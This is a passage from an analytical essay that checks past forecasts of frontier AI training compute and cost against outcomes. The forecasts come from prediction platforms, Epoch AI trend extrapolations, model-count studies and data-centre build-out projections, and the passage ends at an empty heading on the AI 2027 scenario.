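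The superforecasters may have forecast training compute more accurately than spending. Their separate forecast of chip prices implies roughly 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar, so $35 million would have bought about 2.5×10^25 FLOP, slightly more than GPT-4 used. This estimate is rough because it multiplies two medians, and a realistic total is nearer 10^25 FLOP if the price assumes chips running at full speed. Still, their low spending forecast partly reflected an expectation that chips would be cheap.

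The organisers later reviewed the 38 questions that had resolved by mid-2025. Their summary, Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong*, gives no separate score for the spending question, but it covers four other measures of AI progress, including tests of mathematics and general knowledge. On those four, superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7% to what happened, and domain experts 24.6%. Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. Neither individual forecasters nor the group median beat a formula that continued the current trend, although the median was much more accurate than a typical individual.

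### The largest run by year

Metaculus' *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)* (2022) opened on 12 October 2022, with parts for 2023, 2025, 2032, 2052 and 2122. It was part of a tournament on statistics from the website Our World in Data. Metaculus also recruited nearly 20 "Pro Forecasters" for the tournament from the most accurate 2% of its users. Metaculus' *Forecasting Our World in Data* (2023) presented the forecasts on 1 February 2023, six weeks before GPT-4's release.

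According to a later transcription of that report's table, the professionals' medians were 6.5×10^24 FLOP for 2023 and 2.9×10^25 for 2025, and the public's were 1.3×10^25 and 6.6×10^25. The professionals' figure for the end of 2023 was less than a third of the compute OpenAI had already used on GPT-4. In December 2023 Google announced Gemini Ultra, which outsiders estimated had used about 5×10^25 FLOP, so the error for that year may be larger. By the end of 2025 the largest known run was Grok 4, which used 17 times the professionals' median for that year and 8 times the public's.

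These medians also imply dates for reaching 10^26 and 10^27 FLOP, if each group expected the growth rate it forecast between 2023 and 2025 to continue. The public's medians grow by a factor of 2.25 a year and reach 10^26 FLOP in July 2026, about 16 months after Grok 3's release. The professionals' medians grow by a factor of 2.1 a year and reach it in August 2027, 30 months after the release. At these rates, the public's medians reach 10^27 FLOP in 2029 and the professionals' in 2030. If Mythos 5 or GPT-6 Astra passed 10^27 FLOP in 2026, the public's implied date was nearly three years too late and the professionals' about four.

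The professionals did worse than the open crowd for both years. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a similar pattern in an experiment that Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher, ran on AI benchmarks from 2021 to 2023. The Metaculus crowd and Steinhardt were the best calibrated, while superforecasters on another platform, Hypermind, underestimated progress by the widest margins. In both comparisons, people chosen for their records on other subjects were too cautious about AI, though two comparisons are limited evidence.

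In one archived copy of the Metaculus question *What will be the highest estimated computation (in FLOP)*, the community's median forecast was 2×10^25, with a 50% chance that the answer would lie between 1.3×10^25 and 3×10^25 and an 8.5% chance that it would exceed 10^26. The archived copies lack year labels, but this is almost certainly the forecast for 2023, updated after GPT-4 came out, because the median nearly equals GPT-4's estimated training compute. As a forecast for 2025, it would have meant no growth in two years. The median was right if GPT-4 was the largest run of 2023 and 0.4 orders of magnitude too low if Gemini Ultra was.

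At some point after mid-March 2025, Metaculus' *What will be the maximum compute (in petaFLOPS-days) ever used in training* (2021) carried a link to the same question with a median of 5×10^26. That is far too low for 2032, so it must be for 2025. It matches the outcome, but xAI had already released Grok 3 at 4.6×10^26, so forecasters needed little foresight to name a similar number. Participation was also modest, as Metaculus counted 98 forecasters across all five years in June 2026.

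### An older question in petaFLOPS-days

The petaFLOPS-days question dates from January 2021. One petaFLOPS-day is a day of computing at 10^15 operations a second, or 8.64×10^19 FLOP. On one part of the question, 43 people forecast a median of 17,000 petaFLOPS-days (1.5×10^24 FLOP), with even odds that the answer would fall between 6.7×10^23 and 3.2×10^24 FLOP.

Archived copies of the Metaculus page differ on how that part resolved. One gives 13,500 petaFLOPS-days and another gives 321,000, though both show the same forecast. The lower figure is almost certainly right, because both copies also record a community score of 26.7, on a scale where a forecast spread evenly over the whole range scores zero. A result of 321,000 would have been far out in the tail of the forecast and should have produced a bad score, while 13,500 was close to the median. The lower figure equals 1.2×10^24 FLOP, an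 eighteenth of GPT-4's compute, so the date it applies to must fall before GPT-4's release. The crowd was 0.1 orders of magnitude too high, so it did not always underestimate.

The 321,000 figure belongs to a later part, and 31,700 to a date in between. In FLOP these are 2.8×10^25 and 2.7×10^24, and most of the tenfold jump is due to GPT-4. No forecasts for those two dates survive in the copies, so neither can be scored. The higher figure does show how much error the estimates used to settle such questions can introduce. It is a third (0.12 orders of magnitude) above Epoch AI's central estimate for GPT-4, and the crowd's error on the earlier part was no larger than that.

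In January 2025, a month before Grok 3's release, Metaculus's median forecasts were 5.2×10^26 FLOP for one future date and 6.2×10^27 FLOP for a second, no later than the end of 2030. If the first date fell in 2025 or early 2026, its median was almost exactly right. But the community's middle range for that date was 8.4×10^25 to 3.8×10^27 FLOP, a factor of 45, which was wide enough to contain nearly any plausible outcome.

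### The cost of the most expensive run

Metaculus' *What will the most expensive AI training run be* (2023) opened on 19 June 2023 and drew 25 forecasters. Only one part of it had resolved by the end of 2024. Metaculus lists 17 forecasters for that part, with a median of $128 million and a middle range from $60 million to $214 million. The result was $178 million, which was within the range and 0.14 orders of magnitude above the median. The part must be for 2023, because the result had appeared by October 2024, too early for a final 2024 figure.

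GPT-4 had been out for three months when the question opened, so the forecasters were partly guessing the cost of a run that had already happened. There is also no settled way to measure that cost. Epoch AI's *How much does it cost to train frontier AI models* counts only the cost of energy and of the share of the hardware's useful life that a run uses. Poleg's *The price of the frontier* uses Epoch's data to July 2026 and finds that the most expensive run cost roughly ten times as much as GPT-4. If that run cost close to the $500 million reported for Grok 4, GPT-4 cost about $50 million by this method. $128 million would then have been too high rather than too low for a forecaster who was thinking only of GPT-4.

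In October 2024, the Metaculus medians on the same question were $379 million and $873 million for the next two years listed. One of those years is probably 2025. Compared with the $500 million figure for Grok 4, the first median would be 0.1 orders of magnitude too low and the second 0.2 too high, so the forecast was good either way.

### The annulled question on 10^26

Metaculus' *Will the US government deem that an AI model has been trained* (2024) was the closest to a direct question about the first threshold. A yes required an official finding, before 2026, that a model had used at least 10^26 FLOP. The question opened on 15 February 2024 and drew 32 forecasters. Their forecast stood at 90% when Metaculus annulled the question on 20 January 2025, the day President Trump revoked the reporting order.

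The question was annulled and has no official score, but the forecasts are still evidence of what the crowd believed. The government could correctly find that a model had passed 10^26 only if somebody had trained one, so forecasters who gave 90% to the finding should have given at least 90% to the run. A run did pass 10^26 before 2026, so their Brier score for that event would be 0.01 or better.

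That is good but not very impressive. The 90% is the community's final forecast, made when xAI had probably finished training Grok 3 and the deadline was still more than eleven months away. A forecast from the question's opening days would test foresight much better. The annulment also distorts the overall record, because a tally of only resolved questions includes several forecasts that were too low for 2023 and 2025 but omits the one case where the crowd confidently and correctly predicted that a run would pass 10^26 in time.

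### Markets with few traders

On Manifold, a market on whether a training run would exceed 10^28 FLOP before 2026 reportedly stood at about 9% in the spring of 2025. The largest known run of that year was a twentieth of that size. Even Amazon's data centre in Indiana would have needed more than a year to perform 10^28 operations. The 9% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.008, which is less impressive than it looks because the event was close to impossible. A forecast of 1% would have scored 0.0001.

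Manifold's *Will a machine learning training run exceed 10^26 FLOP in China*, which has a deadline of 1 January 2027, is still open. It stood at 73% in May 2026, when its 13 traders had exchanged a total of 539 units of play money. In April it had stood at 71% on a total of 481 units, so the probability rose two percentage points as another 58 units were traded.

Some of the trading came from an automated account that posted its reasons. It had been betting on "no" because of an estimate of 50%, which turned out to be a placeholder, and it switched to "yes" when a new calculation gave 75%. The new calculation put two Chinese models, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-2.5, at 0.15 to 0.30 of the threshold. The account's own figure for DeepSeek-V3, 3.3×10^24 FLOP, was 0.03 of the threshold. The market had only 13 active traders, so a mistake like that can stay in the price, whereas in a market with hundreds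 somebody would profit by correcting it.

Another post gave reasons for selling when the market was at 86%. Chinese companies increasingly train on Nvidia chips in Singapore and Malaysia, and runs there do not count. A run inside China would count only if a credible public report with a valid calculation of its operations appeared by the deadline. The price is therefore the probability of both a run and a report, and the probability of the run alone should be higher.

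Manifold's *Will any frontier-class model training run be announced*, on a run costing more than $1 billion before the end of 2026, showed a 55% probability with no traders, so that figure is just the market's starting price. Metaculus questions attract more people, but the Our World in Data tournament averaged only 19 public forecasters per question. Many of them probably answered several questions, so their errors on compute and on cost are unlikely to be independent.

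### RAND's question on 10^27

The RAND Forecasting Initiative is taking forecasts on whether anyone will train a model with at least 10^27 FLOP before 1 June 2027, with separate answers for American and other developers. To decide the outcome, the administrators will use the developer's own statement if there is one. Otherwise, they will wait for an estimate from Epoch AI, or consult experts if Epoch stops publishing estimates.

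Epoch's confidence grades don't affect how the question resolves. An estimate of 1.0×10^27 would resolve it "yes" even if Epoch graded the estimate speculative, while 9×10^26 would leave it open. Whether GPT-6 Astra resolves the question could depend on which number format an analyst assumes.

If a model qualifies, the question resolves as of the model's publication date, and later forecasts do not count. For example, if Epoch puts Astra above 10^27 next spring, the administrators would discard every forecast made after Astra's publication on 3 September 2026. This rule is sensible because people forecasting after the release might already know about the model.

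If new information shows that a model published before the question opened in September 2025 had already used 10^27 FLOP, the administrators will void the question. Grok 4 is the obvious candidate. If Epoch's figure for Grok 4 is as reliable as Epoch's best estimates, there is about a 15% chance that the true total was above 10^27. If xAI ever disclosed such a total, forecasters who had expected an early crossing would get no credit.

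A Manifold list of predictions for 2026 includes one that Epoch AI will estimate, during the year, that some training run used more than 5×10^27 FLOP. This is another way to avoid the problem of hidden totals, because traders are betting on what Epoch publishes. A larger run that nobody outside the company can measure would not count.

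## Forecasts that extended past trends

A trend extrapolation assumes that a past growth rate will continue. If the largest training run used C operations and the record grows by a factor of g each year, it reaches a threshold T after

years = log(T ÷ C) ÷ log(g)

The usual value of g for training compute comes from *Training Compute of Frontier AI Models Grows by 4-5x per Year*, which Jaime Sevilla and Edu Roldán of Epoch AI published in May 2024. They recommended expecting growth of 4 to 5 times a year as a baseline, before adjusting for bottlenecks. They gave no dates for the two thresholds, but the dates can be calculated from that growth rate and a starting point. GPT-4 is an obvious starting point, released on 14 March 2023 and trained with about 2.1×10^25 FLOP.

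| Threshold | Multiple of GPT-4 | At 4 times a year | At 5 times a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 4.76 | log 4.76 ÷ log 4 = 1.13 years (late April 2024) | log 4.76 ÷ log 5 = 0.97 years (early March 2024) |
| 10^27 | 47.6 | log 47.6 ÷ log 4 = 2.79 years (late December 2025) | log 47.6 ÷ log 5 = 2.40 years (early August 2025) |

Grok 3, the first model credibly above 10^26 FLOP, came out on 17 February 2025, nearly 10 months after the later projected date and more than 11 months after the earlier one. Yet its estimated training compute, 4.6×10^26 FLOP, was almost exactly on the faster trend line. That line grows fivefold a year from GPT-4's 2.1×10^25 FLOP, reaching 4.7×10^26 after the 1.93 years between the two releases. The slower line reaches 3.1×10^26 over the same period.

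Both results can hold because the record rises in jumps. The largest known run went from 5×10^25 FLOP for Google's Gemini Ultra in December 2023 to 4.6×10^26 for Grok 3 fourteen months later, so xAI crossed every threshold in between on the same day. For a threshold of 4.6×10^26, the five-times line would have been right to within a week. For 6×10^25, it would have been 15 months early. When the line meets the top of a jump, its error at a threshold lower down is

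years early = log(size of the crossing model ÷ threshold) ÷ log(g)

For Grok 3 and the 10^26 threshold, this is log 4.6 ÷ log 5, or 0.95 years. So a forecast can have the right growth rate over two years and still be almost a year off on the date a particular threshold is passed.

The two-year match is less certain than it appears. If Grok 3's true training compute was within a factor of three of the estimate, compute grew by a factor of between 2.8 and 8.8 per year after GPT-4.

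### Where the line starts

*Tracking large-scale AI models* (Rahman, Owen and You, 2024) made an explicit forecast that was more cautious than the trend line from GPT-4. It said in April 2024 that the top models would pass 10^26 FLOP that year if training compute kept growing fourfold a year. Judged by Grok 3's release date, the forecast was seven weeks too early, but this is weak evidence of a miss because training may have finished before the end of 2024.

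Starting the trend line from a different model shifts the forecast dates by months. The table shows the dates for three starting models and adds a slower growth rate, explained below.

| Starting model | Growth per year | Crosses 10^26 | Crosses 10^27 | Size expected on Grok 3's release date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 (May 2020, 3×10^23) | 4 times | August 2024 | April 2026 | 2.1×10^26 |
| GPT-3 | 5 times | January 2024 | June 2025 | 6.0×10^26 |
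| GPT-4 (March 2023, 2.1×10^25) | 3.3 times | July 2024 | June 2026 | 2.1×10^26 |
| GPT-4 | 4 times | April 2024 | December 2025 | 3.1×10^26 |
| GPT-4 | 5 times | March 2024 | August 2025 | 4.7×10^26 |
| Gemini Ultra (December 2023, 5×10^25) | 4 times | June 2024 | February 2026 | 2.6×10^26 |
| Gemini Ultra | 5 times | May 2024 | October 2025 | 3.5×10^26 |

Every combination gives a date for reaching 10^26 FLOP that is 6 to 13 months too early. The expected sizes are more accurate, since all of them are within 0.35 orders of magnitude of the estimate of Grok 3's training compute, a difference smaller than the uncertainty in that estimate.

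A forecaster could also start from the fitted trend instead of a single model. Epoch AI defines the "frontier" as the ten largest runs at any time, so a line fitted to it runs through the middle of that group, below the record. If compute grows 4 to 5 times a year, each factor of two between the line and the record makes the forecast date five or six months later. The dates also depend on the estimate of GPT-4's training compute. With growth of 4.5 times a year, the low end of its 90% interval would move each crossing about seven months later, and the high end about six months earlier.

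### How firm the growth rate was

Sevilla and Roldán estimated that the training compute of notable models had grown by a factor of 4.1 a year since 2010 (90% interval 3.7 to 4.6). For models that were among the ten largest by training compute when released, the factor was 5.3 a year (4.9 to 5.7), but growth in this group slowed around 2018 and was 4.2 a year afterwards (3.6 to 4.9).

That last figure leaves out AlphaGo Master and AlphaGo Zero, two game-playing systems from 2017 that used far more compute than anything before them. Including them lowers the growth rate since 2018 to 3.3 times a year, the slower rate in the table. Compute for language models had grown 9.5 times a year since 2017, which Sevilla and Roldán attributed to a late start. Language models caught up with the largest systems of other kinds in about 2020, and compute for the biggest language models then grew around fivefold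 a year, with an interval of 3.1 to 7.3.

To check the range of 4 to 5 times a year, the researchers projected training compute forward from GPT-3 to the release dates of two later record-holders. They got 1×10^25 to 3×10^25 FLOP for GPT-4 and 4×10^25 to 8×10^25 FLOP for Gemini Ultra, and both models fell within those ranges. This is a weak test, because the growth rates were estimated from data that already included both models.

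They also tried a stricter version, using only models released before GPT-3, and got growth rates of about 3 to 7 times a year. Starting from GPT-3, those rates put the 10^26 crossing between May 2023 and September 2025. That range includes Grok 3's release but spans more than two years.

### The second threshold

The trend lines extended from GPT-4 reach 10^27 FLOP between August and December 2025. If no run has crossed that threshold yet, the August date was at least 14 months early and the December date at least 9. If GPT-6 Astra crossed it in September 2026, the errors are about 13 and 8 months. If Mythos 5 crossed it in June 2026, they are about 10 and 5 months.

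Jumps explain less of this miss than of the first one. If Astra's total was 1.8×10^27, the top of the range calculated earlier for runs of 90 to 120 days, then by the formula above, overshooting the threshold accounts for about 4 of the 13 months on the five-times line and 5 of the 8 on the four-times line. Slower growth accounts for the rest. Between GPT-4 and Astra, the record grew by a factor of 3.6 a year if Astra is at the top of its range, and 2.6 if it is at the bottom, 6×10^26.

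The lower end of the 4-to-5 range might still hold if growth is measured over a longer period, starting from GPT-3. Fourfold annual growth from GPT-3 would have brought training compute to 1.8×10^27 FLOP by Astra's release, so a run of that size would be exactly on trend. In September 2026, Epoch AI still estimated that training compute for the largest language models had grown fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval of 4 to 6.

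Restarting the trend line at the newest record, Grok 3, would not have helped. That line reaches 10^27 in August or September 2025, at least a year ago. A model that has just broken the record by a factor of nine is a poor starting point, because the next record may not come for a long time.

### The forecast in dollars

Epoch AI's *Trends in the dollar training cost of machine learning systems* (2023) extended the trend in spending. It estimated the cost of training 124 systems released between 2009 and 2022, and forecast that the most expensive run at the start of 2025 would cost $380 million, with a 90% interval from $55 million to $1.5 billion.

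The study charged each run for the share of the chips' working life that it used up:

cost = training compute ÷ (peak chip speed per dollar × utilisation × working life)

The study assumed 35% utilisation and a working life of two years. The formula leaves out staff, experiments and electricity. For GPT-3, the study estimated that electricity cost about a fifth as much as the hardware.

Simply extending past trends would have given a much lower forecast. The most expensive system in the data was Minerva, a Google language model from June 2022, at $3.27 million. Costs across all the systems had grown by 0.49 orders of magnitude a year, or about threefold. Starting from Minerva's cost, that rate would put the most expensive system at roughly $60 million by the start of 2025. Among the 25 largest-scale systems, costs had grown by only about 0.2 orders of magnitude a year, which would give about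 $10 million.

The author thought the cost estimates were probably too low. The formula gave a cost of $3.2 million for Google's PaLM, while other people's estimates ranged from $9.2 million to $23.1 million. The author adjusted for biases like this one, partly by intuition, and reached an independent forecast of $200 million, then raised it to $380 million by giving more weight to other researchers' views. Cotra's forecast for the same date was $1 billion.

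The most expensive run of 2025 with a published estimate is Grok 4, which Epoch AI puts at $490 million. The 2023 study forecast $380 million, which is 0.1 orders of magnitude lower. Two adjustments narrow the gap. The study used 2020 dollars, and US prices rose by roughly a quarter over the next five years, so its forecast is about $470 million in 2025 dollars. The Grok 4 estimate also includes around $40 million of electricity, so the hardware cost was about $450 million.

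Grok 4's cost is less certain than this agreement suggests. Epoch AI calculated it from rental prices and again from the purchase price of the chips plus power, and got $490 million both times. But both calculations use the same estimate of 246 million H100-hours, which Epoch AI inferred from xAI's often vague statements. To perform 5×10^26 operations in that many H100-hours, the chips would have needed to run at 57% of their 16-bit peak speed, which is above the usual range. At 40%, the run would have taken about 350 million H100-hours and cost nearly $700 million. That is still well inside the forecast's interval, but the interval spans a factor of 27, so this is a weak test of the forecast.

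Forecasts based on judgement were much more accurate here than mechanical extrapolations of the trend. The $60 million extrapolation was too low by a factor of eight and the $10 million one by a factor of about fifty, mainly because their starting point was out of date. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022. At the rough cost of $50 million given earlier, spending had nearly reached the extrapolated $60 million more than two years early.

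The dollar forecast also implied a training run above 10^26 FLOP. The superforecasters' answers in 2022 implied a rate of 7×10^17 FLOP per dollar, at which $380 million buys 2.7×10^26 FLOP. The Metaculus professionals' median for the end of 2025, presented one day after the study came out, was 2.9×10^25 FLOP, about a ninth as much.

*The rising costs of training frontier AI models* (2024), a successor study covering up to 45 models, found that the cost of hardware and energy for frontier runs had grown 2.4 times a year since 2016, with a 95% interval of 2.0 to 3.1. A tenfold rise from GPT-4 to Grok 4 would mean that costs grew 2.7 times a year, which is inside that interval. But in July 2026, a year after Grok 4, Poleg's chart still showed a rise of only about tenfold, which lowers the average growth since GPT-4 to 2.0 times a year. Recorded spending, like recorded compute, had fallen behind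 the earlier trend, though the chart can't include models whose cost nobody has estimated.

### How many models would follow

Two studies from the spring of 2025 forecast how many models would exceed each threshold. Kumar and Manning (2025) published *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count* in April, and Epoch AI published its study in May. Epoch AI's "by 2026" here means by the start of that year.

| By the end of | Epoch AI, above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^26 | Kumar and Manning, above 10^27 |
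|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | About 10 | 7 (3 to 11) | 0 (0 to 0) |
| 2026 | About 30 | 24 (12 to 38) | 2 (0 to 5) |
| 2027 | About 80 | 47 (27 to 81) | 10 (1 to 20) |
| 2028 | Not stated | 81 (45 to 148) | 27 (9 to 56) |

The ranges are 90% intervals. Epoch AI also used scenarios, which run from about 10 to about 80 models for the end of 2026.

Epoch AI projected the largest training run of each year from spending on the cluster, computing speed per dollar, and the length of the run. The median scenario started with a $3 billion cluster at the beginning of 2025 and assumed that spending would grow about threefold a year. It also assumed that speed per dollar would grow by a factor of 1.3 a year and that the length of the run would grow 13% a year from 100 days. Together, these trends would increase training compute by a factor of 4.6 a year.

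The forecast used three more inputs to get from the size of the largest run to a count of models: the number of notable models released each year (growing 18% annually), the number trained with more than a tenth of the largest run's compute (growing 11%), and the historical spread of models' compute below the largest run. For the early years, the count depended heavily on the second input. Using the spread from an unusual year could also change the count by a factor of two.

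Kumar and Manning projected the total compute used for AI, allotted 40% of it to training released models in 2025 and 2026 (30% after that), and divided the training share among models of different sizes. They assumed the total would grow by a factor of 4.1 a year, a weighted average of an outside forecast of 3.4 and the historical rate of 6.3. They gave the outside forecast three times the weight of the historical rate, a choice they called subjective.

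In their model, the largest run each year uses between 5% and 50% of that year's training compute. Notable models used a total of 1.35×10^26 FLOP in 2023, which would grow to 2.3×10^27 by 2025 at 4.1 times a year. The largest run of 2025 would therefore use between 1.1×10^26 and 1.1×10^27 FLOP, with a logarithmic midpoint of 3.6×10^26. Grok 4 used about 5×10^26, close to that midpoint. The same calculation for 2026 gives a midpoint of 1.5×10^27, which is within the range calculated for Astra.

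Both studies tested their methods on past years. Epoch AI fitted its model to data up to 2022 and predicted how many new AI models in 2024 would exceed each of four high compute thresholds. The predictions were off by an average of five AI models, or 8.5 when using data only up to 2019. These tests extended the compute trend directly, so they did not check the spending forecasts that drive the published projections.

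Kumar and Manning's intervals contained the actual count in all twelve of their comparisons for 2020 to 2023. For example, four AI models had passed 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2023, and their interval was 0 to 5 with a median of 4. However, they had fitted their forecasting model to data from 2017 to 2023, which included the years they tested it on. In four of the twelve comparisons, both the prediction and the actual count were also zero.

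By Epoch AI's central estimates, three models released before the end of 2025 passed 10^26 FLOP: Grok 3, Claude Opus 4 and Grok 4. Claude Opus 4 has about an even chance of having passed it, and GPT-4.5 probably did too. A total of four known models is within the interval Kumar and Manning forecast but well below the ten that Epoch AI forecast.

Some of the gap must be due to missing information. About three-quarters of the models in Epoch AI's mid-2025 table have a compute figure. Four of those are above 10^26, so if the same share holds there, the total would be about five. The true number could easily be higher, because all eight models without a figure came from OpenAI or Google, two of the companies best able to do very large training runs. Two of the eight, o1 and o3, were probably made by further training existing models, and Epoch AI would not count such models separately. The total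 would reach ten only if all six of the others had passed 10^26, or if large models from the second half of the year made up the difference.

The forecasts for the end of 2026 are not due yet. Astra adds one model to the count. GPT-5.5, Claude Mythos and Gemini 4 may also have crossed the threshold, but there are no credible estimates of their training compute. Even if all three did, along with the six models from the earlier table, the total would be 14, just above Kumar and Manning's lower bound and about half of Epoch AI's median. Other large models released in 2026 could raise the total.

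If the counts turn out low, the assumptions about how companies divide their compute are a likely cause. Kumar and Manning noted that published estimates of the share spent on training vary widely, from the 40% they used for 2024 to 90% in another Epoch AI model. Josh You of Epoch AI told Transformer that companies were also putting a lot of compute into experiments. That leaves less for runs near the record size.

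Kumar and Manning's forecast for 10^27 FLOP has so far held up better than the trend line extended from GPT-4. They expected no model above that threshold by the end of 2025, and none is known. Their median for the end of 2026 is two models, which could be Astra and Mythos 5, but their interval starts at zero, so it would also cover no model crossing the threshold by then.

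## Forecasts that counted chips, power and building sites

A bottom-up forecast starts from the machines that companies are ordering and installing, while a trend line starts from the sizes of past training runs. From 2024 onwards, forecasters using the bottom-up method usually predicted computing capacity to within about 0.1 orders of magnitude, but had more trouble predicting how companies would use it. By February 2025, one site had enough chips to train a model past 10^27 FLOP within five months, but the first model that may have used that much compute came out in June 2026.

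### From a building site to a release date

Analysts use chip orders, building permits, power contracts and satellite images to list the clusters that should be working by a given date. They convert the chips into FLOP/s, allowing for utilisation, and multiply by an assumed run length to get training compute. To estimate a release date, they add the run length and some time for testing to the date the cluster starts work.

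Patel and Nishball published most of the ingredients for such a forecast in June 2024. They reported that OpenAI and Microsoft, xAI, Meta and others were racing to build clusters of more than 100,000 chips. Each would need over $4 billion of servers and more than 150 megawatts of power. The two analysts were tracking over 15 sites that would have room for that much equipment, and they expected one cluster of 100,000 H100s to be working by the end of the year. The forecast then goes as follows:

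1. The cluster has 100,000 H100s and starts work by 31 December 2024.
2. Its speed is 4×10^19 FLOP/s in 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, or 7×10^19 in 8-bit at 35%.
3. After 100 days it has performed 3.5×10^26 operations in 16-bit arithmetic, or 6×10^26 in 8-bit.
4. The run ends by 10 April 2025, and the model comes out by about 10 July.

The first three steps use Patel and Nishball's figures. The two analysts forecast a cluster and the size of training run it could handle, but not a release date, so the last step adds Epoch AI's rule of thumb of three months between training and release.

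The forecast size was right, since Grok 3's estimated 4.6×10^26 FLOP lies between the two totals. The forecast release date was nearly five months too late because xAI beat the "by the end of the year" deadline. Epoch AI's data on large AI data centres show xAI's Colossus 1 site in Memphis reaching 100,000 H100s on 2 September 2024. A 100-day run from that day, plus three months, gives a release on 11 March 2025, three weeks after the actual one.

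The later steps are less certain. The chips in a training run usually work in lockstep, so every chip waits for the slowest. *Multi-Datacenter Training* (Patel, Nishball and Ontiveros, 2024) describes a run at ByteDance in which utilisation fell from 40% to 30% as one chip after another slowed slightly. On 300,000 H100s, the same drop would lengthen a run of 10^27 FLOP from 96 days to 129.

New hardware can also lose time to breakdowns. Patel and Nishball warned in 2024 that a single failed chip could stop a 72-chip rack of GB200s, Nvidia's successor to the H100. Unreliability and downtime were among the main topics of their 2025 follow-up, *H100 vs GB200 NVL72 Training Benchmarks*.

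A training cluster may also be smaller or larger than a data centre. Epoch AI cautions that a company may never use a whole site for one run, even if a network joins all the servers. A company could instead link several sites, as Google did for Gemini Ultra, although Epoch AI considers this uncommon.

### How much capacity arrived

In September 2024, Patel and colleagues reported that companies were preparing clusters of more than 300,000 chips for 2025. Epoch AI measures sites in H100-equivalents, the number of H100s that would match a site's computing speed. Amazon's data centre for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, reached 300,000 H100-equivalents on 23 June 2025, becoming the largest site in the world. It had 470,000 by the end of the year.

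The forecast was right about sites but somewhat high about the number of chips in a single working cluster, at least with three months of 2025 to go. *xAI's Colossus 2* (Ontiveros, Patel and Zhou, 2025) still ranked Colossus 1 as the largest such cluster outside Google in September 2025, with roughly 200,000 H100s and H200s and about 30,000 GB200s. That is about 230,000 chips, or about 275,000 H100-equivalents.

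Patel and colleagues also expected Google to have three campuses around Columbus, Ohio, with a combined gigawatt of power by the end of 2025. Epoch AI's figures for what appear to be the same campuses add up to about 440,000 H100-equivalents by the end of October. If Google had linked the campuses for a single training run at 40% utilisation, it could have reached 10^27 FLOP in 66 days. Nobody outside Google has a good estimate of how much compute its recent models took to train, so outsiders can check only the capacity forecast, not how Google used that capacity.

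Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, published the best-known forecast of clusters in June 2024, in a series of essays called *Situational Awareness*. Its chapter *IIIa. Racing to the Trillion-Dollar Cluster* forecasts a sequence of training clusters, each ten times the size of the one two years before.

| Approximate year | H100-equivalents | Cost | Power | Largest site, by Epoch AI's data |
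|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 10,000 | $500 million | 10 megawatts | Not covered |
| 2024 | 100,000 | Billions | 100 megawatts | 100,000 in September 2024 |
| 2026 | 1 million | Tens of billions | 1 gigawatt | 760,000 in May 2026, with 1.1 million expected in July |
| 2028 | 10 million | Hundreds of billions | 10 gigawatts | 3.7 million expected in January 2028 |
| 2030 | 100 million | Over $1 trillion | 100 gigawatts | No projection |

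Aschenbrenner's forecast extrapolated the trend in training compute and converted it into chips and electricity. He started with GPT-4's cluster of about 25,000 A100s, which he treated as equivalent to 10,000 H100s, and assumed that training compute would keep growing by half an order of magnitude a year. He estimated the starting cost by pricing an H100 at $25,000 and assuming that chips make up about half the cost of a cluster. He then compared the results with reported plans, such as a rumoured one-gigawatt cluster in Kuwait and a $100 billion cluster that Microsoft and OpenAI were said to want by 2028.

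Aschenbrenner's 2024 figure was exactly right for chips but a third too low for power, because he allowed one kilowatt per H100 while citing an estimate of 1.4. In May 2026 the largest site was about 20% short of a million H100 equivalents, and xAI's Colossus 2 was due to close the gap by July.

The 2028 figure is not yet due, but it looks harder to reach. Epoch AI expects no site much larger than Colossus 2 until the second half of 2027. If the largest site stood at 3.7 million in January 2028 and then grew again at the recent average of 3.3 times a year, it would reach 10 million around November. A mid-2026 forum post, *Situational Awareness: A Two-Year Scorecard*, rates only one of the series' eight major predictions, about open-source models, as clearly wrong.

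The ladder's site forecast was nearly right, but it overestimated how much of the hardware a single run would use. Aschenbrenner dated the ladder from August 2022, when GPT-4 finished training. Read literally, it predicts that a run of 2×10^27 FLOP, a hundred times GPT-4's compute, would finish on a million H100-equivalents around August 2026. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra on slightly more than 100,000 newer chips, equal to about 250,000 H100s, or a quarter of the ladder's number. Astra's likely total for a run of 90 to 120 days is 6×10^26 to 1.8×10^27 FLOP, which is 0.1 to 0.5 orders of magnitude below the ladder's figure.

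### When a site could have produced a model above 10^27

The table uses Epoch AI's site data to estimate what a forecaster who knew every opening date in advance would have predicted. It assumes that a company devotes a whole site to one training run from the day the site reaches its listed capacity, that the run uses 16-bit arithmetic at 40% utilisation, and that the company releases the model three months after the run ends.

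| Site and date | Company training there | H100-equivalents | Days to 10^27 FLOP | Release |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colossus 1, 17 February 2025 | xAI | 200,000 | 145 | Mid-October 2025 |
| New Carlisle, 23 June 2025 | Anthropic | 300,000 | 96 | Late December 2025 |
| Fairwater Atlanta, 14 October 2025 | OpenAI or Microsoft | 370,000 | 78 | End of March 2026 |
| Abilene, 24 December 2025 | OpenAI | 250,000 | 116 | Mid-July 2026 |

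Mythos 5, the earliest candidate for a model above 10^27, came out in June 2026, about eight months after the first date in the table. Astra came out nearly eleven months after that date. Even a forecaster with perfect knowledge of the building sites would therefore have been most of a year too early. If the runs used 8-bit arithmetic, they would be shorter and the forecast would be even earlier.

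The same calculation works much better for the sites that companies are known to have used for record-sized runs. For 10^26 FLOP, using Colossus 1 with 100,000 H100s, it gives a release date of 1 January 2025, about seven weeks before Grok 3. For 10^27, the Abilene row gives 19 July 2026, also about seven weeks before Astra, if Astra did cross that threshold. The close match is partly luck, because Epoch AI expects even its best opening dates to be off by more than three months a fifth of the time. The conversion from chips to a date still seems sound, but the method has no way to tell which of the available sites a company will devote to one very large run.

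Enough chips for a 10^26 FLOP training run may also have been installed before anyone did one. About 29,000 H100s could have reached that total in 100 days, and Epoch AI considers its record of the largest sites reliable only from August 2024, so earlier sites of that size may be missing from it. Patel and Nishball wrote in June 2024 that OpenAI had only recently begun training its next tier of model, although it had gained computing power since GPT-4.

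### The AI 2027 scenario

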